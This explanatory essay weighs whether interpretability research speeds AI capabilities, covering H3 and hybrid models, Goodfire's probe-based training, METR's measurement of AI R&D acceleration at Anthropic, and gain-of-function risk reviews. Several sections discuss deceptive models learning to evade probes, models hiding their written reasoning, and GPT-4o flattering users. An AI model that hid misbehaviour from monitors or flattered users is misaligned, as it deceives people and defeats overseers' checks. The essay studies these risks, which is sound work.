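*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) looked for the reason with two simple tests based on research on induction heads. In the induction test, a model reads a string of letters containing a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to name the letter that followed it the first time. In the recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and has to answer "2" when it next sees "a". Small attention models passed both tests, but existing state-space models did not.

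Fu and colleagues concluded that state-space models were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens that are far apart. They designed a layer called H3 to do both. Leaving out some details, it computes:

output = query × memory(previous key × current value)

Queries, keys and values are numbers that the layer derives from each token. When the layer reaches "2" in the recall test, the previous key represents "a" and the current value represents "2". The layer multiplies them and stores the product in its memory, which links "a" to "2". When "a" appears again, multiplying the memory by the query for "a" retrieves "2". H3 uses this stored link, whereas an induction head gets the same result by searching back through the text.

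The researchers then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They also tried hybrids that kept attention in two of the 12 layers.

| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity as a hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated State Spaces, an older state-space model | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
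| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | |

H3 almost matched the Transformer, and the H3 hybrid outperformed it. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) extended H3 so that a layer could repeat the multiplying and remembering any number of times. With 335 million parameters, Hyena predicted text as well as a Transformer but used 20% less computation in training. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as an optimised form of attention.

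Both teams credited Anthropic's study. Fu and colleagues relied on its argument that skills like those in their tests account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. Poli and colleagues extended those tests. They also cited the study as evidence that processing language uses only a small part of attention's power, which gave them a reason to look for a substitute that needed less compute. They wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" research into how Transformers work, among other help, as the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* points out.

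### Hybrid models in 2026

The person who wrote that 2023 post thought this type of design was unlikely to become the state of the art and didn't expect the two papers to bring AGI much closer. A commenter added that researchers had credited interpretability with improvements before, but that none had lasted as models grew.

Hybrids have since become common. Most layers in a hybrid keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, while a few use attention to look up exact ones. Raschka's *Hybrid attention* describes several hybrids. In Qwen3.5, three out of four layers keep a summary. Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 layers of a state-space design called Mamba-2 and six attention layers.

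The most prominent hybrid is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the leading open model (one that anyone can download). Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026) notes that 69 of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a design that keeps a summary, and 24 use full attention.

The doubts of 2023 were therefore wrong about open models, at least if hybrids count as the same type of design. Only the companies that make the strongest closed models know what designs those models use. Sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens, is a competing approach found in DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2, although the newer GLM-5.3-Flash combines it with Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka warns against crediting a model's results to its hybrid design without a controlled comparison, because training data and many other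 choices also affect the results.

### How much difference Anthropic's study made

The popularity of hybrids doesn't show that interpretability produced them. SemiAnalysis traces Kimi Delta Attention to linear attention and DeltaNet. Linear attention is an older technique that also replaces the search through earlier text with a fixed-size memory. DeltaNet corrects an old link when it stores a new one, a kind of correction that Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proposed in 2021, before Anthropic published its study. H3 itself took its multiplications from linear attention.

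Nemotron has a closer connection to H3. Albert Gu and Tri Dao created Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, partly by simplifying H3's layout. Dao had been one of H3's two lead designers. H3 lacked Mamba's main advance, a memory that keeps or discards information depending on the input. Still, ideas from Anthropic's study reached at least one family of current models.

Fu and colleagues' perplexity figures suggest that hybrids would have worked without H3. The H3 hybrid beat the Transformer by 1.0 points, and a hybrid built from Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction test, beat it by 0.8. Presumably the two attention layers could handle the lookups, so the skills H3 added mattered less. They may matter just as little in the hybrids of 2026, which also contain attention. But this was one comparison between small models, and the 0.2-point difference between the hybrids could matter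 more in large ones.

The recall test was not new either. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it, so someone could have found the weakness of state-space models without Anthropic's study. The study contributed a reason to believe that such a simple test mattered for real language. Much of H3's speed came from a separate method of using computer chips efficiently, which didn't depend on interpretability.

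This evidence suggests that the study slightly sped up research that others were already pursuing. The speed-up may have been larger, because nobody knows how long Dao and others would otherwise have taken to arrive at H3's layout. The study's benefit to safety is at least as uncertain, so it isn't necessarily net positive even if the speed-up was small.

### Whether the benefits rise together

H3 worried some safety researchers when it came out, and the discussion that followed led Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write about whether to publish interpretability research. They claimed that interpretability becomes more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for safety. If they are right, its small effect on capabilities so far isn't reassuring, because the tools may still be too weak to help with anything.

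One researcher who defends this view imagines a tool that explains AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, in enough detail for a programmer to rewrite it as an ordinary program. The researcher thinks that safety requires this level of understanding, and that anyone who had it could also build better systems. They doubt that people could tell in advance which insights would help safety more than capabilities, and compare the problem to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs.

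The strict version of the claim has a striking consequence. If capability progress always equals k times safety progress, then C = kS, and the formula for net effect becomes:

net effect = S × (a − kb)

A better interpretability tool increases S but can't change whether the part in brackets is positive. Suppose k is one half, so each unit of safety progress comes with half a unit of capability progress. If a unit of capability progress does three times as much harm as a unit of safety progress prevents, every advance in interpretability does net harm, and a bigger advance does more. If the two amounts are equal, every advance does net good.

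The history up to 2025 is even less favourable. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that interpretability has improved AI systems many times. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus examined what an image classifier responds to and used what they learned to build a record-breaking classifier. Potts also cites H3, but could find no comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing the model's internal workings.

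An interpretability discovery may help safety more than capabilities. Safety researchers have few ways to detect a model's hidden goals, so a single method that worked would help them a great deal, while capabilities researchers already have many ways to improve a model and may gain little from one more. At least one useful tool, the probe, already has an obvious safety purpose and no obvious use in building stronger models. A probe is a small program trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity, and developers use probes to detect people who are trying to misuse a model.

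A commenter on the H3 case concluded that researchers should choose narrower targets, preferably what models value. The commenter argued that general studies of how Transformers work mostly produce results that help capabilities, because easy capability improvements are more common than easy safety improvements. Another commenter replied that broad research is more likely than a narrow project to help with problems nobody has thought of yet.

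Hobbhahn and Chan's claim seems most plausible for general theories of how networks learn, because anyone can apply those to a new design. It is less plausible for a tool that answers one question about one model, such as a misuse probe. Soares's case for closing interpretability research before it becomes dangerous is therefore stronger for general theories than for misuse probes.

### Interpretability as a training method

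H3's designers used interpretability to decide what to build. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use it during training as well. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) sets out the company's plan, which it calls "intentional design".

In ordinary training, each example changes a model's parameters in whatever way makes the desired output more likely. Goodfire gives the example of a text in which someone does simple maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire took the change that one such text would cause and split it into labelled parts, including maths, pirate speech and, less predictably, a habit of starting sentences with "So". A developer could then keep the maths part and reject the others.

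Deleting the pirate part from each change doesn't work, because the model learns it another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this, at least for fairly simple behaviour. In the long term, it hopes an AI with a written set of principles will watch each step of training and decide what the model should learn from it.

A developer could use the same control to stop a model from learning deception or to make it learn programming from fewer examples. Goodfire expects both benefits, including "a dramatically better return to scale". It says it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence, and that it wants to speed up alignment methods because other companies are racing to build one. Those companies could still use any method Goodfire publishes or sells.

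### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Goodfire's first large test dealt with false statements. To reward a model for accuracy, a developer has to check what it writes, which takes a lot of work when each answer contains dozens of claims. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead tried to judge accuracy from the internals of Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

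The researchers had Gemma write long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and marked the false claims. The researchers trained probes to predict those marks from Gemma's internal activity. Gemma then kept, withdrew or corrected each claim the probes flagged. Two more probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely.

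The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of the reduction didn't come from a more truthful model:

| What reduced the false claims | Reduction, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The trained model made fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| Seeing corrections earlier in an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The model corrected or withdrew false claims | 13 |

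The 58% reduction also depended on generating 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and picking the best. Without any extra training, the original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when the researchers gave it the same monitoring and put its corrections into its answers. Even with the complete system, the probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of the ones they caught. Gemini supplied the training labels and also did the final grading, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, although the researchers also checked results by hand.

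Without inserted corrections, Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't simply become more cautious. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other tests moved by a point or less. The training improved accuracy in long answers without improving general ability, which counts against a strict link between the two benefits.

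The method could have a larger effect on capabilities than the results from this one model suggest. The researchers spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps of training, and they estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Unlike RLVR, probes could supply cheap rewards for work that no program can check. Prasad and colleagues want to try them on flattery and long-winded code. If the approach worked for research judgement, labs would have a strong commercial reason to adopt it.

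### The loss of an independent test

Many of Goodfire's critics want to use interpretability to check whether a finished model is safe, and they worry that a tool used to train the model may no longer be a reliable test of it. This concern is separate from whether interpretability speeds up progress. For example, if a probe detects lying and developers train the model until the probe stops firing, the model may have stopped lying, or it may now lie in a way the probe can't detect.

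Training models against a probe could make the probe useless. In an invented example, 50 of 100 models are honest and 50 are deceptive. The probe clears 90% of the honest models and 10% of the deceptive ones, so 45 of the 50 models it clears are honest. Training against the probe then teaches the deceptive models to evade it, and it clears 90% of them too. Now only 45 of the 90 models it clears are honest, the same proportion as among all 100 models.

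A commenter in the debate explained why critics care more about a model's internal workings than about its behaviour. If developers train a model to behave well, they can still check its written reasoning for signs that it is only pretending. If they also train the reasoning, they can still look inside the model. If they then train on what they find there, they have no deeper level left to check.

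Goodfire accepts that the tension is real and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, while a single inspection before release can use slower, more thorough ones. But Goodfire admits that this approach is untested, and that tools that share an assumption about how models store information could fail together.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defends this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to rule out measures of internal activity. He argues that researchers need experiments to find out whether these do more damage than the measures already in use. He doesn't know whether training against one probe would also defeat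 a new probe or a different kind of tool.

Nanda considers some methods more dangerous than others. Nanda worries more about retraining the probe regularly, for example every 100 steps, than about leaving it fixed, because a model that has to evade one probe after another may become hard for any probe to read. A method is safer if the model has an easy way to learn the right behaviour, since training tends to take the easiest route. Nanda also points out that there may be less to lose than critics assume, because nobody yet has a lie detector for AI that Nanda would trust.

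The critics' best answer is that labs may not wait for the evidence. One critic expects a lab to adopt any useful training method unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide things. Nanda thought labs would be slow to adopt these methods because they would have to change complicated training software. But another commenter estimated that adding a probe would take a few days, and Nanda conceded that the simplest version would be only "fairly annoying". That makes it more urgent to do the experiments before the methods are ready to sell.

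Prasad and colleagues provide some early evidence. After training, their reward probes identified good corrections about as well from the trained model's internal activity as from the original's. But during training, the probes read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's words. The trained model could affect its score only through what it wrote, so disguising its internal activity would have done little to raise that score. This seems a sensible precaution, but it makes the study a weak test of what would happen if developers trained directly against a model's own internal activity. The researchers say that more training might teach a model to evade the probes.

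### Training on written reasoning

Labs have more experience with training on written reasoning. A critic who replied to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* recalls that Anthropic at first trained on its models' reasoning, and that OpenAI had to write a paper to make the case that such training teaches models to hide what they are doing. OpenAI tested this in 2025 by penalising what a model wrote in its reasoning. The critic adds that OpenAI still uses a method that trains on reasoning and hasn't shown that this method avoids the problem.

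OpenAI's experiment is only a partial guide to what would happen with internal activity. A model can leave a plan out of its written reasoning and still carry it out, but it can't leave out the internal activity that produces its behaviour. It would instead have to carry out the same plan through activity that the probe doesn't detect, which may be harder to learn. Researchers can also train a new probe to detect that activity, whereas they can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

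In another respect, it is more dangerous for a model to learn to hide a flaw in its internal activity than in its written reasoning. Anyone can read the reasoning, compare it with what the model did, and notice that something was left out. Reading internal activity requires a tool, and if the tool has stopped working, its failure to find a flaw looks the same as there being no flaw. A lab that wants to train with probes could first try them on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can tell whether training removed it or only hid it from the probe, and whether a tool kept out of training still finds it.

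## Whether the benefits and risks of research can be estimated

A lab deciding whether to train on a model's internals, or to publish a new account of how Transformers work, would ideally put numbers into the net-effect formula, but almost all the numbers so far have been guesses or invented examples. Biologists had the same difficulty in 2014, when the U.S. Government stopped funding some risky experiments and paid for a long study of whether they were worth the danger.

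### The funding pause and the Gryphon study

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause applied to experiments reasonably expected to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It followed the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu experiments of 2012 and, according to Selgelid (2016) in *Gain-of-Function Research*, later reports of accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories. Earlier arguments about dual-use biology had mostly concerned deliberate misuse, but people now also asked whether a dangerous virus might escape from a laboratory by accident. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced new review rules, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

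During the pause, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised first on how to design an independent assessment of the risks and benefits, and then on how the government should judge proposed experiments (NSABB 2016, minutes of the January meeting). The National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to do the assessment and commissioned Selgelid to write a separate ethical analysis.

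Gryphon's study, led by Casagrande, took eight months and ran to about a thousand pages. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) divides the work into three parts. Gryphon estimated the risk of accidents in numbers, estimated the risk of theft and misuse partly in numbers, and assessed the benefits separately. Throughout, it examined how the risk changes when a laboratory works with a modified virus instead of a natural one.

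Comparing modified strains with natural ones matters because natural viruses can escape from laboratories too. In an invented example, a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic. A natural strain would kill 10 million people, so the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A modified strain would kill 15 million, so the expected toll is 1,500. The experiment adds only the difference, 500 expected deaths a year. But if the laboratory would otherwise have studied a natural strain that could kill 20 million, the modified strain is the safer choice. The estimate of added risk therefore depends on which natural strain the analyst picks. When Casagrande presented the study again in February 2016, the agenda included whether to compare modified viruses with the 1918 pandemic flu.

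*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate that accidents in this kind of research in the United States had between a 0.002% and 0.1% chance of starting a global pandemic each year. Gryphon also found that deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents, and that an outbreak of a natural influenza strain from a laboratory could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. If a modified virus were no deadlier than that, accidents would cause between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year, a thousandfold range.

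The same article then doubles the probability to include misuse and multiplies it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the world's research. That gives a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%. Multiplying by four also assumes that laboratories elsewhere are about as safe as American ones.

Gryphon described the benefits mostly in words. According to Selgelid, Casagrande told the advisory board in September 2015 that there wasn't enough data to do anything else. Laboratories keep records of infections, so an analyst can count accidents and divide by years of work. But research produces a benefit only if the experiment reveals something useful, a health agency or vaccine maker acts on it, and a pandemic of the right kind then occurs. Critics thought disease surveillance was too weak to spot a dangerous strain in time, and that companies were unlikely to stockpile vaccines against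 a strain that hadn't yet appeared in nature.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that the risks must be offset by benefits that safer methods can't provide. This is the counterfactual test that the net-effect formula applies to S, and it makes the benefit even harder to measure.

A benefit described only in words can't be subtracted from a death toll, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to offset the deaths. Suppose pandemics of the relevant kind kill 200,000 people a year on average, nearly all of them in rare disasters. To offset 80 expected deaths, the research would have to reduce that toll by 0.04%, which seems achievable. To offset 80,000, it would have to reduce the toll by 40%, which would be very difficult for any research programme. Both figures are within Gryphon's range, so justifying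 the experiments could be easy or nearly impossible.

Few outsiders could check the study in time to influence the decision. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, had less than a month to comment before the board met, and chose to examine only the chapter on accidents. Gryphon's own researchers Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) were also dissatisfied with the evidence on accidents, and called for more basic research in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*.

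### Two estimates from the same accident data

Before Gryphon started, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby had made their own estimate. They accepted that nobody can predict what terrorists will do, but thought the history of laboratory accidents was good enough for a calculation:

expected deaths = chance of a pandemic × deaths if one happens

Selgelid quotes Daniel Rozell's summary of other researchers' risk estimate, which was based on infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels. They estimated that one laboratory working for one year had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The summary puts the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

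The top figure, 1.4 million expected deaths, is the highest probability, 0.1%, multiplied by the highest death toll, 1.4 billion. The bottom figure, 2,000, uses the same probability with the lowest death toll, 2 million. With the lowest probability, 0.01%, it would be 200, so the inputs give a range of 200 to 1.4 million expected deaths. Most of that range comes from the death toll, which varies 700-fold, while the probability varies only tenfold.

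Lipsitch and Inglesby also made an estimate from records of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which gave a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time laboratory worker per year. A laboratory with ten such workers would have a yearly chance of roughly 0.5% to 6%, at least 50 times higher than the estimate based on laboratory-years. Even the accident rate, which should be the easiest input to measure, depended heavily on which records they used.

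Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two H5N1 teams, replied with a calculation that started from the same data. He argued that his laboratory took special precautions, and concluded that it would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic per year | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
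| Lipsitch and Inglesby | one laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% | 200 to 1.4 million |
| Fouchier | his own laboratory | 1 in 33 billion | at most 0.04 |
| Gryphon | accidents in all U.S. research | 0.002% to 0.1% | 80 to 80,000 |

The figure of 0.04 assumes that Fouchier's pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people, the worst case that Lipsitch and Inglesby considered. The disagreement therefore comes from the probability of a pandemic, not its size. Fouchier's estimate of that probability is between 3 million and 33 million times lower than theirs because of how much he thought his precautions reduced the risk.

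A hypothetical example shows how precautions could produce such a gap. A laboratory takes seven precautions, each of which stops 90% of accidents. If they fail independently, only one accident in 10 million gets past all seven. But perhaps they all fail together in one accident in 1,000, because an emergency leads staff to abandon several procedures at once. The precautions then reduce the risk only about a thousandfold, rather than ten-millionfold. Even a century of safe operation might not reveal which figure is closer to the truth.

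For that reason, a tiny probability can be less informative than it looks. Someone who gives Lipsitch and Inglesby a 1% chance of being right, and uses their lowest probability, should expect one pandemic per million laboratory-years, which is still 33,000 times Fouchier's rate. The expected rate therefore depends far more on the chance that Fouchier's method is wrong than on the number it produced.

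Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed Fouchier's estimate. Selgelid adds that even if Fouchier was right about his own laboratory, other people might repeat the work in less careful laboratories. A government deciding whether to encourage a whole type of research therefore needs to know about the laboratories that will take it up later, while a funder deciding about one laboratory can ask about its precautions.

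### What a calculation cannot decide

In an analysis written for the same review, Selgelid considers what people would still dispute if they all agreed on the numbers. His main example is the decision whether to do a gain-of-function study on H5N1. Without the study, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people. The study has a 50% chance of providing control measures that would reduce that toll to 40 million. But it adds about a 1.1% chance of a pandemic from an accident or misuse, including a 0.06% chance of one that kills 2.5 billion.

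| | Expected deaths | Worst outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't do the study | 10,000,000 | 100 million deaths |
| Do the study | 9,660,000 | 2.5 billion deaths |

Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths should do the study, but someone who follows the maximin rule, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, should not. Selgelid doesn't think either rule is always right. He gives the example of a bet in which you roll a die, lose $100,000 if it lands on six and win $20,001 otherwise. You gain 83 cents on average, but most people would be foolish to accept because they could lose their house. Maximin, on the other hand, could forbid research with enormous likely benefits because its worst outcome, though extremely improbable, is slightly worse than the worst outcome of not doing it.

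A close decision also requires precise estimates. The study in the example saves an expected 340,000 lives, but that advantage would disappear if the chance of the worst pandemic were 0.074% instead of 0.06%. Gryphon's estimate for accidents varied 50-fold, so no real assessment could settle a choice this close.

Other disagreements are about what to count. Some people value scientific knowledge for its own sake, while others value it only if it improves people's lives. People also disagree about how much weight to give benefits that arrive decades later, and whether it is fair to put everyone at risk when people in rich countries will get most of the benefit. Selgelid therefore proposes judging each study on eight considerations instead of calculating a single total. They include how important the research question is, whether safer work could answer it, how manageable the risks are and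 whether other countries accept them. He uses these considerations to place studies on a scale from most to least acceptable. He also argues that policy in a democracy should reflect how much risk the public, and not only scientists, is willing to take.

Most of this applies to AI as well. People who live far from any frontier lab, for example, share the danger without having been asked. But maximin is less useful for AI than for biology. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction think it could happen with or without any particular safety project, so the worst outcome is the same either way and maximin doesn't favor either choice.

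### The same calculation for an AI paper

Suppose an interpretability paper helps developers find hidden goals in their models, which lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. The paper also shows how to make models more efficient, so dangerous AI arrives sooner, and each day of lost preparation raises that chance by 0.0003 percentage points.

If the paper brings dangerous AI forward by one day, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.0007 points overall. If the paper brings dangerous AI forward by ten days, it raises the chance by 0.002 points. The net effect is zero at three days and eight hours.

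So the decision depends on whether the paper brings dangerous AI forward by one day or ten, and existing estimates differ by much more than that. The alignment researcher who made the 1% estimate thinks that a tenth of all AI researchers, working freely on safety, would bring dangerous AI forward by at most about five weeks over a decade. By Steiner's rough count, a tenth is 30,000 people. At that rate, a team of five working for a year would bring it forward by less than a minute. To bring it forward by ten days, a single paper would need to have more than a quarter of the effect that those 30,000 people had in ten years. Steiner would reply that a few papers have a far larger effect than the average.

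The harm of a lost day is just as uncertain. In the version of Soares's model with serial work of uncertain length, a lost year does two percentage points of harm, or about 0.0055 points a day. At that rate, which is 18 times the figure in the example, the paper would do net harm if it took away more than about four and a half hours.

A paper can also be harmful in expectation even though it will probably do good. If a paper has a 90% chance of losing one day and a 10% chance of losing 30, it lowers the risk by 0.0007 points in the likely case and raises it by 0.008 points in the unlikely one. On average it raises the risk by about 0.0002 points, though a researcher who considered only the likely case would publish it.

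Lipsitch and Inglesby could count infections when they estimated risk. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much an interpretability paper lowers the risk of one, and nobody will be able to observe that AI arrived ten days early. The speed of AI progress is the part of the calculation that people have the best chance of measuring.

### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

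From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals that tests AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures. The project took 11 weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

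The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure was 1.4. METR said this could be because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

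METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the faster pace. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain. Outsiders can't check METR's reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of what might slow progress. Anthropic was making the kind of decision this debate is about, because it thought publishing a safety assessment in full could advance its competitors' capabilities.

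The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who has written about handing safety research over to AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Experts can misjudge the pace of the whole field, which is a reason not to rely on their guesses about how many days are lost because of a project.

Even a rough measurement can matter if a company has agreed in advance to act on it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The confidence interval includes values above and below two, so the measurement alone couldn't settle whether Anthropic had. Cotra notes that Anthropic had written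 earlier that week, in a filing for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

### From faster progress to the effect of one project

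METR's measurement covers everything that made Anthropic's models better, so it doesn't separate the contribution of safety research from that of capabilities research, new employees or AI assistants. If a company doubled its speed, its safety teams could have contributed a great deal or nothing.

Cotra's explanation of the figures suggests how one might connect a research team's work with overall progress. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each originally contributes one unit of growth a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, doubling total growth from two units to four requires methods to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If methods originally contributed two-thirds of the growth, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

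Better methods require both researchers and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, and the speed at which methods improve depends on the square root of the researchers' labour:

speed of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

A company therefore needs nine times the labour to improve methods three times as fast with the same computing power. Cotra estimates that doubling Anthropic's progress took four to nine times the labour at first, and perhaps takes ten times by now, because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

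The same model can be run in the other direction. If 10% more people work on capabilities, methods improve about 5% faster. Overall progress speeds up by 2.4% if methods account for half of it and by 3.3% if they account for two-thirds. The researcher who defends safety work with capability side effects guessed a similar figure, 3%. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the model and the guess depend on similar assumptions about how much computing power matters. The model also treats researchers as interchangeable, but Steiner denies that they are.

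A lab could measure one project's effect more directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with a technique from its safety team and one without. If the lab's capability index is rising by two points a month and the model without the technique scores half a point lower, the technique advances capabilities by about a week. In the invented calculation, a paper that sped up capabilities by a week would do net harm. The true speedup would be smaller if a capabilities team would soon have found the same technique, and larger if the technique led to further discoveries. When the field progresses twice as fast, a half-point gain saves half as many days, although each day may matter more because fewer remain.

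In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. They suggest testing AI on both kinds of work, surveying staff, and running randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI, though the trials would take much more effort. They say that little such data exists and that it isn't clear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. Where the figures are commercially sensitive, companies could give them only to auditors or government officials.

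Surveys are the cheapest of these and probably the least reliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could influence the replies. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Researchers asked how much their own safety project advances capabilities would have the same difficulty, and would also have a reason to give a low estimate.

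Even an exact count of lost days would leave the benefit of the research unmeasured. Chan and colleagues warn that safety progress is harder to measure than capability progress, partly because an AI system that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety method look successful. But a lab doesn't always need to measure the benefit. If it expects to learn as much about hidden goals from an existing model as from a stronger one trained for the purpose, it can choose whichever would lose fewer days. Similarly, Gryphon's comparison of modified and natural viruses could show how much risk an experiment added, but not whether the knowledge was worth that risk.

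## Whether review of risky research works

Someone has to approve or refuse a risky experiment even when its effects are hard to estimate. The United States has rewritten its rules for making these decisions in biology several times since 2004, usually to fix a problem with the previous version. An AI lab that reviewed its own safety projects would run into many of the same problems.

### From a list of experiments to a ban

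After the anthrax attacks of 2001, scientists and officials worried that terrorists could use published biology to make weapons. In 2004 a committee of the National Academies produced the Fink report, the first to call for extra oversight of dual-use research. The committee listed the kinds of experiment that should be overseen and recommended a federal advisory board, which the government set up a year later as the NSABB. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the Senate in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* that experts then disagreed for years about what the rules should cover. Definitions broad enough to include the dangerous studies would also have held up many harmless ones.

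| Rule | What triggers review | Who decides on a project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fink report, 2004 | a list of worrying experiments | nobody, because it was only advice |
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | one of seven kinds of experiment on one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins | the researcher's institution and the funding agency |
| Pandemic pathogen framework, 2017 | work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | the funding agency, on the advice of a health department panel |
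| Combined policy, 2024 (never in force) | both of the above, with many more pathogens | much as before |
| Executive order, May 2025 | work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread | funding agencies, which had to suspend it |
| July 2026 policy | work on any biological agent that could have one of seven dangerous outcomes | the funding agency, on the advice of a national body, with a ban on the most dangerous work |

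The dual-use policies settled the argument about definitions with a grid of 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment, so anyone could check whether a project was on it. Wolinetz thinks that having to comply also made scientists consider how others might misuse their methods, which years of debate had not achieved. But someone whose pathogen wasn't among the 15 could ignore the policies, a weakness Wolinetz calls "checkbox compliance".

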